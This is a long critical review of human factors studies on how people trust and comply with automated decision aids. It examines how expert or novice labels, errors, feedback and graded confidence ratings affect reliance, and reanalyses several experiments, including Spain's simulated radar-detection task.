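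Misses had little effect on reliance. In the first block, students relied on the system's silence 31% of the time if it made misses and 32% if it never did, and Mayer and colleagues found no significant difference in any block or age group. They suggest that participants learned about the system only from what happened when it gave an alert. In a study they cite, Sanchez (2006), participants instead learned from both kinds of error. With a system that made only false alarms, people almost always relied and almost never complied, and with one that made only misses, they did the opposite. Sanchez had given his participants examples of both errors beforehand, which may have helped them notice misses.

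Mayer and colleagues also tried to explain why a description affected students' use of a 90%-reliable system in the warehouse when the label had made no difference at 90% in luggage screening. They argue that screeners had a single task and so had enough attention to notice that the aid was good, while students busy with barcodes had to rely on the description. But those students had already responded to the type of error in the first block, when the system made only about four mistakes, so they could learn something about its performance. The two results may not need separate explanations. In the first block, the difference in compliance between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions was only borderline significant (p = .05), and an effect of that strength could easily appear in one experiment and not in another.

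## Why errors may cost an expert-labelled aid more

Spain attributes the decline of the expert-labelled aid in luggage screening to the breakdown of the perfect automation schema, an expectation that automation will make almost no errors. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) proposed this schema in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* to explain why students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to neglect useful advice from an automated aid.

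According to the schema, a user starts out expecting the aid to be right nearly every time. A mistake contradicts this expectation, so the user notices and remembers it more readily than the aid's correct verdicts. The user then underestimates the aid's reliability. As a result, the user stops following the aid even where its advice would help. Researchers call this disuse.

Selective memory could make an aid seem much less reliable than it is. Suppose an aid is right on 180 of 200 bags, and a user remembers all 20 errors but only half of the correct verdicts. The user remembers 90 correct verdicts out of 110, so the aid seems 82% reliable instead of 90%. A user who believes they are right 85% of the time would then ignore an aid that is better than they are.

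The schema concerns automation in general, so it doesn't by itself imply that errors will reduce compliance more under one label than the other. Spain suggests that an expert's errors violate the expectation of perfect performance more than a novice's do. Compliance should then fall faster with the expert-labelled aid and, if this effect is large enough, end up lower than with the novice-labelled one.

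### Evidence for the schema

The nearly 275 students in the three experiments from 2002 generally preferred to rely on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred the schema from the mismatch between what students reported and what they did. No questionnaire yet existed to measure the schema, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who expected perfection were also the ones who neglected the aid.

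*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments in which disuse was extreme. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was there. They saw the answer from a program called a contrast detector only after recording their own. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among participants who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions.

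It is less clear that the program's errors caused this. In one of the experiments, only 23% of participants justified their choice by saying that they trusted the program less than themselves. Others may have wanted to earn the coupons through their own work. When participants see the program's verdict also seems to matter. In a similar experiment, they saw it before they answered, and they were wrong on 27% of slides when the program was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as excessive reliance on the program. Participants who gave the verdict some weight would show the same pattern even without relying on it too much, but they had clearly not dismissed it. Users in the tractor and warehouse experiments also got the aid's signal before they acted, so the 81% figure probably exaggerates how much disuse to expect from them.

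Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, came closer to observing the whole sequence. According to Swanson's (2010) summary in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, people at first believed the aid would outperform them, even if they knew it was imperfect. Once they thought they had spotted a target it had missed, they stopped trusting it and neglected its advice, although the experimenters had told them it would do better than they would. People who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more, but they relied on a less reliable aid as much as on a more reliable one.

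Other users have reacted more moderately. Lee and Moray (1992) had participants run a simulated orange-juice plant in which a pump sometimes malfunctioned. According to Spain, trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault and took time to recover after severe ones. But Dzindolet and colleagues point out that participants rarely switched between automatic and manual control, even after a failure. An error can therefore damage trust without much effect on use.

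### Why users might overlook an expert's errors

High expectations could also protect an expert-labelled aid. Users who look for confirmation of what they already believe may miss its early errors and dismiss the ones they do notice as unlucky exceptions. The difference in compliance between the two labels would then persist after the aid had made errors.

Spain combines this idea with the schema. He writes that expectations may lead operators to seek out confirming information, and that they may therefore judge imperfect expert systems more harshly than novice ones. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because someone who wants to confirm that an aid is an expert should be lenient about its errors.

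In an experiment by Bahner, Huper and Manzey (2008), which Swanson describes, participants with perfect automation relied on it completely and looked at no other information, while those with imperfect automation were less complacent. When the imperfect automation failed, the participants who had looked at other information caught the error and the rest missed it. An expert label could also discourage checking, as the favourable description seems to have done in the tractor experiment.

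The two accounts conflict only over errors that users notice, because an unnoticed error can't damage an aid's reputation. The schema account predicts that each noticed error will damage an expert-labelled aid's reputation more than a novice-labelled aid's, while the confirmation account predicts that it will damage the expert-labelled aid's reputation less.

### How ordinary learning would change the gap

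Users might also treat both aids alike and gradually revise their estimates as they see more cases. The following hypothetical calculation illustrates this. It starts with estimates of 95% for the expert-labelled aid and 72% for the novice-labelled one, close to what students in Mayer and colleagues' first study expected after a favourable or unfavourable description. It arbitrarily gives each estimate the same weight as 20 past cases.

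The user of the expert-labelled aid therefore starts as if it had already been right in 19 of 20 cases, and the user of the novice-labelled aid as if it had been right in 14.4 of 20. If each aid is then right in 70 of its first 100 cases, the new estimates are:

Expert-labelled aid: (19 + 70) / 120 = 74.2%

Novice-labelled aid: (14.4 + 70) / 120 = 70.3%

After 200 cases with 140 correct, the estimates are 72.3% and 70.2%. The gap has shrunk from 23 points to about 2, which would rarely be enough to change a decision. After *n* cases, the gap is 23 × 20 / (20 + *n*) points. It approaches zero but never becomes negative, because both users add the same evidence to starting estimates of equal weight. A closing gap therefore does not show that users punish experts more severely.

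Giving extra weight to both aids' errors doesn't produce a reversal either. If every error counted as two, the estimates after 100 cases would be 59.3% for the expert-labelled aid and 56.3% for the novice-labelled one. Both users would badly underestimate their aid, as the schema predicts, but the expert-labelled aid would still have the higher estimate. A reversal occurs only if users give more weight to the expert-labelled aid's errors than to the novice-labelled aid's. The last column of the table shows the effect of counting each of the expert-labelled aid's errors as 1.2 errors.

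| Estimated reliability | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | Expert-labelled aid with extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first case | 95% | 72% | 95% |
| Aid 70% reliable, after 100 cases | 74.2% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| Aid 70% reliable, after 200 cases | 72.3% | 70.2% | 68.5% |
| Aid 90% reliable, after 100 cases | 90.8% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| Aid 90% reliable, after 200 cases | 90.5% | 88.4% | 88.8% |

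With this small penalty, the estimates for the 70%-reliable aids become almost equal after 100 cases and reverse by 200. At 90% reliability, the expert-labelled aid keeps the higher estimate because it makes too few errors for the penalty to matter much. Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants held beliefs about reliability that fit this pattern at both levels. The match is only suggestive, because the penalty of 1.2 was chosen to produce it and other explanations could fit two results equally well. But it shows that a reversal at 70% and none at 90% could have the same cause.

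A reversal could also occur without any special penalty if users held their starting estimate for the novice-labelled aid much more firmly than their estimate for the expert-labelled one. In this example, it would need more than 12.5 times the weight. Even then, the novice-labelled aid could never lead by more than 2 points, because its estimate starts at 72% and the evidence moves it towards 70%. If users initially expected less than 70% from the novice-labelled aid, the two estimates would approach 70% from opposite sides and could not cross.

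Real users don't weigh all cases equally. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), participants trusted the aid less and thought it less reliable when its errors were more recent. If recent cases count more, the influence of the original description fades sooner. This would happen with both labels, so the gap between them would close faster but not reverse.

### High expectations and all-or-none beliefs

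The schema combines high expectations of automation with all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. These two beliefs may have different effects. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* presents a questionnaire that measures them separately. Participants in two studies completed it, used imperfect aids and reported their trust. According to the summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the two beliefs were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking significantly predicted how much trust fell after errors.

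This weakens the case for a special penalty on expert labels, because a flattering description clearly raises expectations but need not make people think in all-or-none terms. Two users might both expect an aid to be right 95% of the time. The first holds the kind of estimate used in the table, and an error in the first case lowers it only to 90.5%. The second is 90% sure that the aid is perfect and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. These beliefs also average 95%, but a single error rules out perfection, so the estimate falls to 50% at once. If the aid is then right in 70% or 90% of cases, this user should soon realise that it is better than a coin toss. The estimate would stay low only if the user stopped paying attention to the aid.

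Some descriptions, such as Mayer and colleagues' promise of error-free performance, encourage all-or-none thinking more than others. If all-or-none beliefs caused reversals, students who read that promise should have been especially likely to show one, but they showed no reversal. However, few of them may have taken the promise literally.

### Whether people forgive experts less

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three online experiments, each about ten minutes long, that tested the schema. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers of a reactive mineral, with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI), a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. Everyone read that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. Each participant made ten decisions.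 For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for an applicant with no job and large debts.

| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | Experienced colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Mineral containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the colleague most in every task. In all three experiments, those who had seen the error thought their adviser less reliable and followed its recommendations less closely or trusted it less. However, they were no less forgiving of the machines than of the colleague, which contradicts the schema's prediction that an error damages trust in a machine more than in a person.

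Participants also underestimated the advisers' reliability. Their average estimates were 85% for loans, 77% for X-rays and 75% for minerals, although every adviser was right in at least nine of ten cases. An underestimate alone is therefore not enough to identify the schema, since people can also underestimate human advisers, without any special reaction to automation errors.

Rieger and colleagues couldn't distinguish inattention from excessive trust, so they excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly. They made up between 13% and 21% of the people who received that recommendation in each experiment. Some of them may have been the people the confirmation account describes, who trust an adviser too much to notice its errors. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to an error they notice than of how often they overlook one. Participants also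 received three correct recommendations between the error and the questionnaire, so their trust may have partly recovered by then.

The human colleague in these experiments was always experienced, so the effect of being human could not be separated from the effect of being an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues separated the two in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* by describing the adviser in a simulated medical X-ray task as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant received perfect advice, then imperfect advice, then perfect advice again. Participants' trust, use of the advice and estimates of its reliability all rose in the first phase, fell in the second and recovered in the third. They trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, but their forgiveness after the errors did not differ between the three.

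This is the most direct evidence against a special penalty for experts, because people who read that their adviser was an expert were no less forgiving than those who read that it was a novice. But both advisers were human, so a penalty could still apply only to machines that people believe are experts, as the comparison in Madhavan's 2005 dissertation suggests. An experiment could test this by giving expert and novice labels to the same AI and using the same three phases.

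The ranking also helps explain why earlier studies disagree about whether people prefer human or automated advice. An AI can seem better than a human novice but worse than a human expert, so the answer depends on which of the two experimenters compare it with.

*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) found similar reactions to a different kind of failure. Participants received a preselection of job candidates from a human, an automated system or a combination of the two. For one group, the preselection consisted mostly of men, which suggested unfair bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less overall, but the kind of support made no difference to how they perceived this violation.

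### How trust responds when reliability changes

Trust recovered in the X-ray task when the advice became perfect again, but it doesn't always follow reliability so closely. In two online experiments, participants used advice from an automated aid to judge whether a briefly displayed image contained more blue or more orange squares. In the first, 53 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and 45 used one whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups. In the second, 49 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and their trust rose over the first four blocks before levelling off.

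Trust declined in the aid that improved from 50%, which ordinary learning can't easily explain. The aid's cumulative accuracy rose from 50% after the first block to 75% after the last, so users who kept an accurate count should have trusted it more. Early failures seem to have had a lasting effect on trust, whereas in the 2006 dissertation, recent errors mattered more.

The lack of feedback may explain some of this. The squares were split 51 to 49, and nobody told participants whether they or the aid had been right, so they often had no way to recognise an improvement. In the first block, people trusted the 70%-reliable aid less than others trusted the 50%-reliable one. Users without feedback may keep a first impression because nothing clearly contradicts it, and the effect of an expert label could last for the same reason.

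### Errors by medical AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes cases in which trust collapsed after people saw a medical AI make errors, even though its performance had stayed within expected limits. The perfect automation schema predicts this loss of trust, but ten of the studies described over-reliance, automation bias or confirmation bias, with clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations. Another five reported neutral or mixed effects, including no measurable change in trust.

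How users react to an error may depend partly on their skill. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The students also trusted AI more. They may have been less able to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and users who don't notice an error have no reason to lose trust. If people do punish expert-labelled aids more for errors, the effect should therefore be strongest among users who can spot the errors or who receive feedback that reveals them.

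## The experiment with confidence ratings, where the expert advantage was reported to last

Spain's participants received feedback after every image, so they had many chances to learn how good their aid was. He still reported that they complied more with the expert-labelled aid "over the entire experiment".

He published two sets of results from this task. Spain and Bliss tested 41 students in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, and the dissertation describes an experiment with 115. Neither text states whether the 41 were among the 115, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

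### The task and the measure of compliance

Students played military analysts who searched simulated radar images for an enemy soldier or vehicle. Enemies faced left and friendly objects faced right. Each image stayed on the screen for one second. The aid's message then appeared, and the student answered "present" or "absent". Students gained one point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

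Each student judged 96 images with moderate noise ("clear" images) and 96 with heavy noise ("poor" images). Even the clear images were hard. Within each set of 96, the aid rated 24 images at 75%, 24 at 50% and 24 at 25%, and gave no advice on the other 24. The ratings were accurate, since a target appeared in 18 of the images rated 75%, 12 of those rated 50% and 6 of those rated 25%.

Because every message stated that a target "could be present", compliance meant answering "present" even when the confidence rating was 25%. The instructions likewise described a correct "absent" answer as dismissing a false diagnosis.

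### A difference in poor images only

Spain and Bliss found that the label had no significant effect when images were clear. Students answered "present" to about 18 of the 24 images rated 75%, 13 of those rated 50% and 8 of those rated 25%. When images were poor, the effect of the label depended on the rating.

| "Present" answers out of 24, poor images | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | Difference |
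|---|---|---|---|
| 75% rating | 20.34 | 17.82 | 2.52 |
| 50% rating | 15.74 | 12.81 | 2.93 |
| 25% rating | 8.95 | 10.09 | −1.14 |

The differences were 11 percentage points at 75% and 12 at 50%. The difference at 25% was in the opposite direction but was not significant. Spain and Bliss mention only the highly confident aid in their abstract, although the evidence is weaker there than at 50%. They report p = .05 at 75%, but their test statistic corresponds to p = .057. At 50%, they report F = 6.91, but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 4.7, with p near .04. The label probably had an effect when the images were poor, but the size of that effect is very uncertain because each group had only about 20 students.

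Students also seem to have given more false alarms in poor images when the aid had the expert label. At a 75% rating, they answered "present" to 87% of empty images when the aid had the expert label and 74% when it had the novice label, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). At 50%, the printed rates are 68% and 58%, and the difference was significant. The 58% is probably a misprint, because the same figure appears as the average for both groups together. If that average is right, the novice group's rate was about 49%.

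These numbers also show that students could see little. With the expert-labelled aid at 75%, they answered "present" to 20.34 images, of which about 5 were empty. The other 15 or so were among the 18 images with a target, a hit rate of about 84%. Students were therefore no more likely to answer "present" when an image held a target than when it was empty.

The paper came third in a national competition run by a technical group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) said that participants were more likely to comply with the expert aid, but left out that this happened only with poor images. Spain and Bliss did not analyse change over time, so their results cannot show whether the difference lasted.

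### The larger experiment

Spain excluded nine of the dissertation's 115 students because they had given the same answer to every image. That left 80 with an aid, 40 for each label, and 26 in a control group without an aid. Excluding people who have stopped trying is reasonable, but someone who always answers "present" also complies with the aid as much as possible. Spain does not report how many of the nine had each label, so the exclusions could have made the gap between the labels larger or smaller.

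Students complied with the expert-labelled aid on 58% of trials and with the novice-labelled one on 52% (p = .013). The difference amounts to about four extra "present" answers in every 72 images with advice. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published difference and test statistic, runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

The expert-label group answered "present" more readily than the novice-label group, with a response criterion, c, of −0.17 compared with −0.03. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 45% (p = .016).

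The dissertation's table of averages is unreliable for poor images. The compliance figures in the 50% and 75% columns match those that the text gives for ratings of 25% and 50%. The figures that belong under 75% are missing, and the bias figures are in reverse order. The text gives 82% for the expert-labelled aid at a 75% rating, and the novice group's overall average of 52% implies a figure of about 76% for the novice-labelled one. With these corrections, the results are:

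| Share of "present" answers | Expert-labelled aid | Novice-labelled aid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images, 75% rating | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Clear images, 50% rating | 51% | 48% | 3 points |
| Clear images, 25% rating | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| Poor images, 75% rating | 82% | about 76% | about 6 points |
| Poor images, 50% rating | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
| Poor images, 25% rating | 41% | 39% | 2 points |

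The largest gap is again for poor images rated 50%. The gaps in the other five conditions are between 2 and 6 points, so the general claim that people complied more with the expert-labelled aid depends heavily on that one condition.

In the original table, the 25% column for poor images has two figures that match none of the ratings, 57% for the expert label and 53% for the novice label. They are probably the results for images without advice, which would explain why the other columns are shifted by one. If so, the expert group answered "present" slightly more often even when the aid gave no advice. The label may have made people expect targets in general, or the two groups may have differed by chance from the start. Either way, part of the gap between the groups for poor images would not be a response to the aid's messages.

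### Why the aid seemed not to improve detection

Spain found that students with an aid were no more sensitive than those without one, with an average d′ of 0.29 against 0.31 in the control group. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable did improve people's discrimination. Spain's aid was less informative. A student who answered "present" when the aid's rating was 75%, answered "absent" when it was 25%, and guessed when it was 50% would have been right on two-thirds of the images that came with advice. But this should still have been some help to people who could barely see the targets.

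The lack of benefit is more likely due to the way Spain measured sensitivity than to the false alarms at high ratings, which he suggests cancelled the benefit. The figure of 0.29 appears to be an average of d′ values calculated separately for each rating. Among images that all have a 75% rating, the aid's message is always the same, so it can't help anyone tell which of them contain a target. The useful information is in the differences between ratings, which this method leaves out.

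When the ratings are combined, the published averages imply that students with an aid answered "present" to about 66% of the target images with advice and 45% of the empty ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.54, well above the control group's 0.31. This is only an estimate from group averages, but it suggests that the aid helped and that the published comparison couldn't detect the benefit.

### Whether the gap lasted

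Spain had predicted that compliance would fall faster with the expert-labelled aid, and that high ratings would reduce the fall. Compliance did fall across sessions in the sample as a whole. But his claim that the expert advantage held throughout rests on the overall averages of 58% and 52%, which can't show whether the gap changed over time.

The test he reports for his prediction doesn't settle this either. He tested the interaction between label, rating and session, which was far from significant (F = 0.36), but this interaction only shows whether the gap changed differently at different ratings. If the gap had shrunk from 12 points to 6 to 0 at all three ratings, the three-way interaction would have been zero even though the label's effect had disappeared.

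Spain gives no separate result for the relevant interaction, the one between label and session alone. It was presumably not significant, since he does not include it among the significant effects in a later analysis of all four factors. The confidence interval for the average gap ran from 1 to 11 points, so a moderate decline in the gap could easily have gone undetected.

The same analysis found a significant interaction between label, session and image quality (p = .020), meaning that the gap between the labels changed differently over time in clear and poor images. For example, the expert advantage may have faded in one and grown in the other. Spain didn't break this result down by label. He then examined a different interaction, between rating, session and image quality, and reported how compliance changed for both labels together.

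There are two reasons to doubt the result. First, the same F value (3.99) and p value appear on the preceding pages for an effect on trust, so one of them may be a copying error. Second, Spain reports no significant interaction involving label and session for false alarms, and a large change in the gap in "present" answers should also have affected answers to empty images. The false-alarm result is the dissertation's best support for a stable gap, although the analysis included images without advice, which could have diluted any change.

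#### Two sessions or three

It is also unclear what a session was. According to the procedure, each student completed two sessions of 96 images, one with clear images and one with poor images. But the analysis has three sessions, and all three contain clear images. Most likely, Spain divided each set of 96 into thirds of 32 images and called each third a session.

If he did, "session 1" combines a student's first 32 images with images 97 to 128, which the student saw after a break and half an hour of using the aid. The analysis would then measure change within each half of the experiment but not between the halves. If the expert-labelled aid had a 12-point advantage throughout the first half and none in the second, each "session" would show a gap of 6 points, and the advantage would seem stable although it had disappeared halfway through.

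Comparing the first half with the second would be more informative. Half of the students should have seen the clear images first and the other half the poor ones, so image quality would balance out across the group. The dissertation doesn't include this comparison.

#### What happened to trust

Trust in the two aids became more similar. Before the task, students rated the expert-labelled aid 1.18 points higher than the novice-labelled aid on a seven-point scale. In the questionnaires after each half, the average difference was 0.47 points (3.31 versus 2.84). Some statements were worded differently after the task began, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a drop of more than half suggests that experience weakened the label's effect on trust.

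Students still estimated the expert-labelled aid's reliability as higher, at 57% compared with 50% for the novice-labelled one (p = .06). In the luggage experiment, participants with a 70%-reliable aid thought the novice-labelled one was more reliable. It is hard to say which of Spain's groups was closer to the truth. The aid was right half of the time, as the novice group thought, if every message counts as a claim that a target is present, but it was accurate throughout if the percentages count as the advice.

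There is therefore no sign that the novice-labelled aid overtook the expert-labelled one. If it had done so by the end, the expert label's early advantage must have been much larger than the 6-point average. A change that large would probably have produced a clear interaction between label and session, unless the division into sessions concealed it. The evidence that the expert advantage didn't gradually fade is much weaker.

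#### Falling compliance in clear images

For clear images, Spain gives compliance in each session for both labels combined.

| Share of "present" answers, clear images | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% rating | 74% | 75% | 63% |
| 50% rating | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| 25% rating | 36% | 28% | about 35% |

(The last figure is an estimate from the overall average of 33%, because the text doesn't give it.)

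Students seem to have used the ratings less by the third session. The difference between their answers at ratings of 75% and 25% was 38 points in the first session, 47 in the second and only about 28 in the third. Learning how accurate the ratings were should have made this difference larger. The students may have grown tired or started to trust their own view of the image more.

### How often students should have answered "present"

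Spain judged whether compliance was appropriate by comparing it with the rating. Users should answer "present" to 75% of the images rated 75%, and likewise for ratings of 50% and 25%. At a 75% rating, students complied too much with the expert-labelled aid in poor images, where they answered "present" 82% of the time, and too little with the novice-labelled aid in clear images, where they did so 68% of the time. At a 25% rating, they complied too much with both aids.

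This standard is a case of probability matching, in which people choose each option as often as it turns out to be correct. It feels fair but is correct less often than always choosing the likelier option, which researchers call maximising. In an example from *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, one button wins on 70% of trials and another on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, compared with 58% for matching.

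The same arithmetic applies to the radar task. Consider a student who learns nothing from the image and sees a 75% rating. If the student always answers "present", three in four answers gain a point and one in four loses a point:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.50 points per trial

If the student matches the rating, answering "present" at random 75% of the time, the share of correct answers is:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

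The other 37.5% are wrong, so matching earns 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 points per trial, half as much.

| Points per trial for a student who learns nothing from the image | Always "present" | Matching the rating | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% rating | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 50% rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% rating | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

To score the most points on poor images, where students saw almost nothing, they should have answered "present" every time the aid gave a 75% rating. By that standard, the 82% that Spain called over-compliance was too low, and the expert label moved students closer to the best strategy. At 50%, where the label had its largest effect, the extra "present" answers made no difference to the average score. Both groups answered "present" too often by points and by Spain's standard only at 25%.

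The label therefore made little difference to scores on poor images. Given the compliance figures above, the expert group would gain about 7.7 points from the 24 images rated 75%, and the novice group about 6.2. At 25%, the expert group would gain about 2.2 points and the novice group about 2.6. The overall difference would be about one point, and Spain found no significant effect of the label on scores. Participants with the expert-labelled aid had a higher false-alarm rate, but their additional hits made up for it.

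#### Students who could see something in the image

Always answering "present" would be wrong for someone who could see clearly that an image was empty. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives a formula for the best response criterion when a person has both an aid's message and their own impression of the image:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the probability of a target given the message, and d′ is the person's own sensitivity. The formula assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad, as they were in Spain's task. The more sensitive the person is, the less the message should shift their criterion.

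In clear images, students' average d′ was between 0.45 and 0.79, depending on the rating. For a d′ of 0.8 and a 75% rating, the best criterion (c) is about −1.4. A student using it would answer "present" to 96% of target images and 83% of empty ones, or 93% of all images with that rating. Students actually answered "present" to 73% of these images with the expert label and 68% with the novice label, so both groups gave the 75% rating too little weight even in clear images.

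Total scores also reflect this. The instructions imply that each set of 96 images began with 100 points. Students with an aid finished with an average of 108.93 for poor images and 126.92 for clear ones. Someone who never looked at an image but answered "present" at 75% and "absent" at 25% would expect to finish with 124. Students therefore finished about 15 points below that expected score for poor images and only about 3 points above it for clear ones.

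#### Why people match

Many people in other experiments also earn less than they could. People rarely maximise, even over hundreds or thousands of trials, according to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people a 93%-reliable aid and compared their sensitivity with the predictions of seven strategies for combining two judgements. Their sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient strategies. In *Leaving money on the table* (127 participants), aided performance fell furthest short of the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

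The averages in Spain's experiment look like matching at a 75% rating, but individual students may not have matched. The group average would also be 75% if three-quarters of the students always answered "present" and the rest never did. Spain reports only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't tell how many students followed each strategy.

Students may also have cared about something other than points. At a 25% rating, someone who sees no target should answer "present" only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The rules penalized both errors equally, but the students were playing analysts whose missed target might be an enemy tank. Spain acknowledges that gaining and losing points is nothing like a soldier's decision to fire. If some students imagined the real consequences of a miss, answering "present" to about 40% of the poor images rated 25% would not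 have seemed excessive to them.

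## Whether graded advice explains the difference

Spain suggests that the type of aid explains why his results differ from those of Madhavan and Wiegmann and of Mayer and colleagues. Their participants used binary aids, which don't show how uncertain each verdict is, while his students also saw a percentage. He thinks the percentage may have led them to judge the aid's failures less severely, so that errors lowered the high expectations created by an expert label less. He says this needs further research.

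Students saw the percentage likelihood of a target, but not how the aid had calculated it. Although Spain describes graded displays as a way to give users insight into a system's algorithm, a figure such as "75%" did not show students why the aid might be wrong, so any leniency would have to come from the percentage itself.

### Six false alerts with and without a rating

Suppose an aid gives 24 alerts and 18 of them are right. A binary aid has then made six errors. But if the aid rated each alert as 75% likely to be right, a user who understands the ratings would expect about six of the images to be empty and has no reason to count those alerts as errors.

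The difference between binary and graded advice matters most for an expert-labelled aid. A user who expects 95% of a binary aid's alerts to be right expects about one false alert in 24. If that expectation were accurate, six or more would occur in only about one in 1,000 sets of 24 alerts, so a user who sees six has good reason to conclude that the description was wrong. A user who expects 72% to be right, as students did after an unfavourable description in Mayer and colleagues' first study, expects nearly seven false alerts and isn't disappointed by six. If each alert carries a rating of 75%, both users should expect six false alerts.

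The mechanism could therefore explain why the novice-labelled aid did not overtake the expert-labelled one in Spain's experiment, but it is much worse at explaining why the expert-labelled aid kept an advantage. A 75% rating means the same under either label, so users who fully believe the ratings should treat the two aids alike from the first trial.

The label could still matter if users believed an expert's ratings more than a novice's. For example, if they moved each novice rating halfway towards 50%, treating 75% as 62.5% and 25% as 37.5%, the expert label should raise compliance at 75%, lower it at 25% and make no difference at 50%. But the largest gap in Spain's data was at 50%, for poor images, and the expert group answered "present" slightly more often even at 25%. This looks more like a general readiness to answer "present" than greater trust in the expert's ratings. Feedback should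 also have shown students that the novice's ratings were accurate, which would have closed the gap.

### Experiments that compared graded and binary alarms

In the 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, participants' main task was tracking, but they also monitored four numbers and judged whether these came from a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. The experiment suggested that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. But it had only four participants, and the advantage over a binary alarm appeared only when their workload was high. The results concern performance and attention, so they provide little evidence about whether people forgive a graded alarm's errors.

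Pilots also made better decisions with graded advice in an experiment that McGuirl and Sarter reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. In Spain's account, the pilots flew 28 simulated flights in icy conditions and tried to avoid stalling, while an automated system helped them monitor the ice. For one group, the system's accuracy was fixed at 70%. The other group saw the system's confidence change between 89%, 50% and 25%. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls and estimated the system's accuracy better.

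The pilots without this information tended to follow the system too often. Graded advice therefore helped by making people more selective, whereas Spain's proposal requires it to stop people from abandoning an aid after errors. McGuirl and Sarter also inferred trust from what the pilots did, as Spain points out, so their results can't show whether the pilots judged errors less severely.

#### Trust and compliance in a simulated chemical plant

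A later experiment measured trust separately from compliance. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Half had a binary alarm, which showed a red light for a faulty container, and half had a graded alarm, which showed red for a probable fault and amber for a possible one. Both systems gave 68 alerts in 100 containers, but only 16 of the graded system's alerts were red, and 14 of those were correct. Half of each group could inspect a container before deciding whether to repair it.

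| Type of alert | Repaired, when inspection was impossible | Repaired without inspecting, when inspection was possible | Inspected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | about 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Graded system, red alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Graded system, amber warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |

People with the graded system clearly distinguished between its two kinds of alert. When they couldn't inspect the containers, they repaired fewer of them and made fewer wrong decisions than people with the binary alarm. They also trusted their system more (p = .003). Spain's proposal predicts this, because most of the graded system's false alerts were amber warnings, which indicated only a possible fault.

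But the graded system was also more useful, because it identified 16 alerts that were nearly always right. People may have trusted it for that reason, without being more forgiving of its errors. The changes in trust over time don't suggest much forgiveness either. Participants first rated their trust after 60 practice containers, during which a sound marked each wrong decision, and again after 100 more. When inspection was impossible, trust in both systems stayed stable. When it was possible, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly and trust in the graded one fell (p = .045 for the difference in pattern).

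The fall in trust may be due to what people chose to inspect. Those with the graded system inspected nearly all the amber warnings, at least two-thirds of which were false, but only about a third of the red alarms, so they saw many of the system's false alerts and fewer of its successes. If this is why their trust fell, they were counting false warnings against the system even though an amber light did not mean a fault was certain.

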